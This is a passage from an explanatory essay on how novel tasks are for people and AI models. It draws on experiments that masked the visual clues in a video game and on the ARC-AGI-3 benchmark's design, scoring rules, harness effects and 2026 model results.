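| Misleading empty space, and platforms and ladders that all look different | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
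| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues masked at once | 20 minutes | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but with plain blocks only 42 of the 120 players did. Hiding the blocks among decoys hurt performance more than removing their meaning, because players no longer knew which places were worth exploring. In the hardest version, they moved about almost at random. Many gave up, even after the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, so 20 minutes may be an underestimate.

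Changes to the physics and the controls mattered less. Turning the screen on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the average time to about 3 minutes, and so did reversing the arrow keys. People evidently expect things to fall down, but they can replace that expectation fairly quickly if they can still see what is on the screen.

The masked versions also look more cluttered, which might itself have slowed players down. Dubey and colleagues checked this with a program that learned by trial and error and had no knowledge of keys or ladders. The full game was too hard for it, so they used a smaller one. Masking the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the look of the platforms made no significant difference to the program. It needed nearly twice as many moves when similar things stopped looking alike, probably because its neural network tends by design to treat similar patches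 of an image the same way. Apart from that version, the games were about equally new to the program, though they differed greatly in how new they were to people.

Prior knowledge can also be a handicap. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess and went straight to the princess, which ended the game before they found the rewards hidden in the empty space. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

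### Whether evolution counts as experience

Some of what the players knew, such as that keys open doors, is too recent to have come from evolution. The habit of dividing a scene into objects appears much earlier in life. Dubey and colleagues cite studies in which two-month-old infants expected objects to move as connected wholes. Infants start to group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly and accurately at 18 to 24 months. This order roughly matches how much each kind of clue helped the players, with the earliest helping most. It suggests that the most useful expectations are partly inherited, although a baby can also learn a good deal in two months.

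Chollet treats evolution as something like the developer of the human mind. By his definition, people show developer-aware generalisation when they cope with something that none of their ancestors faced, such as walking on the Moon or playing a newly invented game.

Evolution passes on very little detail, though. Chollet calls natural selection an extremely "low-bandwidth" channel, because it can transmit only information that affected survival or reproduction, and only about features of the environment that stayed the same for a very long time. The human genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, so it could hold at most about 750 megabytes, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. People inherit expectations that fitted many of the situations their ancestors met, rather than a list of those situations.

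It therefore seems right to count evolution, but as a source of priors rather than as a memory of everything a person's ancestors went through. Chollet's formula adds priors to experience, so which of the two evolution is called matters less than whether it is counted. Leaving it out would greatly exaggerate people's efficiency compared with that of a program that starts blank.

Even if evolution counts as prior experience, the particulars of these tests are still new. A player who has inherited the expectation that objects persist and fall must still find out what the third button does in a game invented last week. The expectation only narrows down what to try.

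Machines can benefit from the same expectations. *Learning to Play Video Games with Intuitive Physics Priors* (2024) reports that programs given hand-made object categories learned simple games faster and more reliably than programs that started from raw pixels. The researchers note that designers have refined classic games to make them easy for people of any age or language to understand. Even when a game of this kind has new rules, it is still designed to suit the way people think.

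### Games without instructions

Chollet designed his first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, to rely only on what psychologists call *core knowledge*, the expectations about objects, goal-seeking agents, small numbers and simple geometry that people probably have from birth or soon after. The test consists of puzzles with coloured grids. A taker sees about three examples of a grid before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to another grid. In 2024, o3 reached 88% on these puzzles.

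*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper about its latest test, explains why the foundation wanted a different format. Developers can have a model write millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions, so the test puzzles are no longer far from the training data. The foundation believes something like this happened with the two earlier tests, deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the grids contained only numbers and the prompt didn't mention ARC, but in its reasoning the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colour code ARC uses.

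ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026 with 135 games. Developers can play 25 of them, and the foundation reserves the other 110 for testing. The reserved games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. A player can use some or all of five keys, an undo button and clicks on single cells. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The games contain no letters, numerals or familiar pictures, and later levels combine what a player learned in earlier ones.

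The designers checked that each game differed from the others by asking whether one program could solve two games while being at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If each game needs 1,000 lines, for example, the pair is too similar when a single program of 1,000 lines or fewer solves both. This resembles generalisation difficulty, since it measures how much solving one game helps with another. But it compares the games only with each other, not with a model's training data.

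The foundation tested candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. It kept a game only if at least two people, usually out of about ten, completed it on their first encounter. ARC Prize describes the test as 100% solvable by humans, but that doesn't mean a typical person can solve all of it. The figures for the public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another.

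A player's score depends on which levels they finish and how many moves they take. For each level, the foundation divides the number of moves in a typical successful human attempt by the player's number, with a cap of 1.15, and squares the result. A player who takes twice as many moves as in the human attempt gets 25% for the level, and one who takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so finishing only the first level of a five-level game earns at most 1/15, or 6.7%.

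At launch, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Google's, OpenAI's and xAI's models scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. Because of the squaring and the weights, a score this low doesn't mean a model understood nothing.

The games keep much of what helped Dubey's players. They remove the meaning of objects but leave distinct objects that behave consistently, so they are closer to the version that took people 4.3 minutes than to the one that took 20. People also see the grid as a picture and pick out the shapes without effort. The models received it as rows of colour codes in text and had to work out which cells formed an object. The core knowledge that every taker supposedly shares may be much harder to use when the grid is given as text.

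### What the early scores measured

In May 2026 ARC Prize published an analysis of 160 recorded games by two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the models often noticed what a button did but failed to work out how it helped them win. In one game, Opus discovered within six moves how to rotate a bucket and how to pour paint from it, but it never combined the two to copy the target pattern.

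The models also had trouble partly because they mistook the games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated a game about matching key shapes as Breakout and wasted its moves testing that idea. Dubey's players made the same kind of mistake when they headed for the princess.

Sometimes a model finished a level without learning how the game worked. Opus beat the first level of one game in 37 moves on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter, but on the next level Opus built on it and never recovered.

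OpenAI later found another cause of these failures, which seem to show that the models were bad at learning from new situations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines the *harness*, the software around a model that passes it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize used a deliberately simple harness, the same for every company's models. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of the moves with brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold at most 42 grids.

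GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in the summer, scored 7.8% on games that the foundation keeps private and 13.3% on the easier public games. When OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, it scored 38.3% and wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

So the early scores partly measured how well a model could play while forgetting why it had made its last move. A person under those conditions might also finish a level and learn little from it. The harness can't fully explain the scores, since models could leave themselves notes, and choosing what to write down is part of learning. But the scores didn't isolate a model's ability to cope with new games.

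Chollet accepted part of the criticism. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considered it fair to use general settings available to every customer, but he ruled out harnesses designed for the test or containing knowledge of its format.

Developer-aware generalisation matters here because a harness can contain its designers' understanding of the games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what had happened so far and use it to plan. Without changing the models, they reached 99% on the public games with Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. They reran low-scoring games with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. The method resembles good scientific practice, but the researchers who chose it could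 study the public games, so they deserve some of the credit.

### Why the scores rose

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra made the largest jump. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its best scores on 55 of the games withheld from the public as 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own, which preserves the model's reasoning and summarises long histories. In a run with OpenAI's harness, Astra scored 98.6% and used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. This is a demanding comparison because the median covers only people who finished the level.

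ARC Prize announced further results on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with OpenAI's harness and 70.3% with the standard one. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with Google's harness and 49.8% with the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly tripled when it could properly remember its earlier moves. Some of that gain may have come from sticking to a plan, but much of it probably came from learning rules that Sol did not know at the start, since a model that already knew how the games worked would have had little to learn from those moves. This counts against the explanation that the games were never very new. They do have simple parts, people designed them for other people, and core knowledge is supposed to be enough to play them. In this respect they are like the sentence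 about the dentist and the umbrellas, which was new only as a whole.

The games may also have become less new after March. Publishing 25 of them showed developers what kind of test to expect, so they could have trained models on similar games, as shash42 suggested could happen with secret tests. Nobody outside the companies can check whether they did, because an audit like the one of CLIP requires the training data.

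Tests of Opus 4.6 provide some evidence from before that could have happened. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using only three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game that the researchers had not worked with. On another it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concludes that specially built harnesses don't carry over reliably to unseen games. The first result also shows that a model available at launch could learn at least one of the games quickly with better support.

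A more favourable explanation is that the models became better at handling new situations. This requires a comparison between models in similar harnesses.

| Model and games | Standard harness | Reasoning kept and history summarised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, games kept back | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Astra did far better than Sol in both harnesses, even though it played harder games, so the change of harness explains only part of the rise between July and September. Astra also beat the human median on nearly every level, which it could not have done by blind trial and error. Its notes suggest that it was working out rules as it played. It invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves should come next.

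However, Astra's efficiency depends on what one counts. The score doesn't include thinking between moves. The run that used fewer moves than people cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempt. Chollet's theory also allows for measures of computing, energy and time, and Astra would look much less impressive on some of them.

The last explanation is that how new the games were depended on the harness. The same Astra played the same games in both conditions, and its best score differed by 37 percentage points. If newness is measured against a record of past situations, the harness matters because it determines how much of that record the model can use. If a model forgets what it learned from the first nine moves, the tenth is almost as unfamiliar as the first. But on the first move there is nothing to remember, so the game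 is equally new in either harness, and a better memory changes how quickly it becomes familiar.

The evidence best fits a combination of these explanations. The rules of each game were new to the models at first, and the better harnesses let them use what they learned. Newer models also learned more from the same opportunities. Nobody can say how much of that improvement came from practice on similar games. Such practice would make Astra's result weaker evidence about situations of a different kind.

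One entry to the foundation's public contest is easier to interpret because *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 &amp; 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how the system learned. Frieder built it from an open model and ran it without internet access. It tried short series of moves, then saved the rules it had confirmed, the guesses it had rejected and useful bits of code in files. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, so whatever it learned about their particular rules was in those files or in the text it was working with at the time. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. One of the submissions Frieder selected did use training on records of earlier play, so even this system was not new to the type of task. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offered $700,000 for the first eligible entry to score 100%, and Faisal reports that nobody won it.

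### Games with fixed rules

ARC Prize does not regard Astra's score as proof of general intelligence. It points out that the games have a narrow format, deterministic rules and fixed goals, so they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

In a deterministic game, the same move in the same state always has the same result, so a player can often establish a rule from one or two observations. A doctor who sees one patient recover after taking a drug has learned very little about whether it works. The games can also always be won with the available controls. Players can restart a level after a mistake, but a forager who eats a poisonous mushroom may die.

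These limits make the games useful for comparing learners, since everyone faces the same hidden rules. Because of the same limits, a model can be very good at discovering the rules of a small closed world but less good at noticing that something is missing from its picture of an open world. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of applying known ones.
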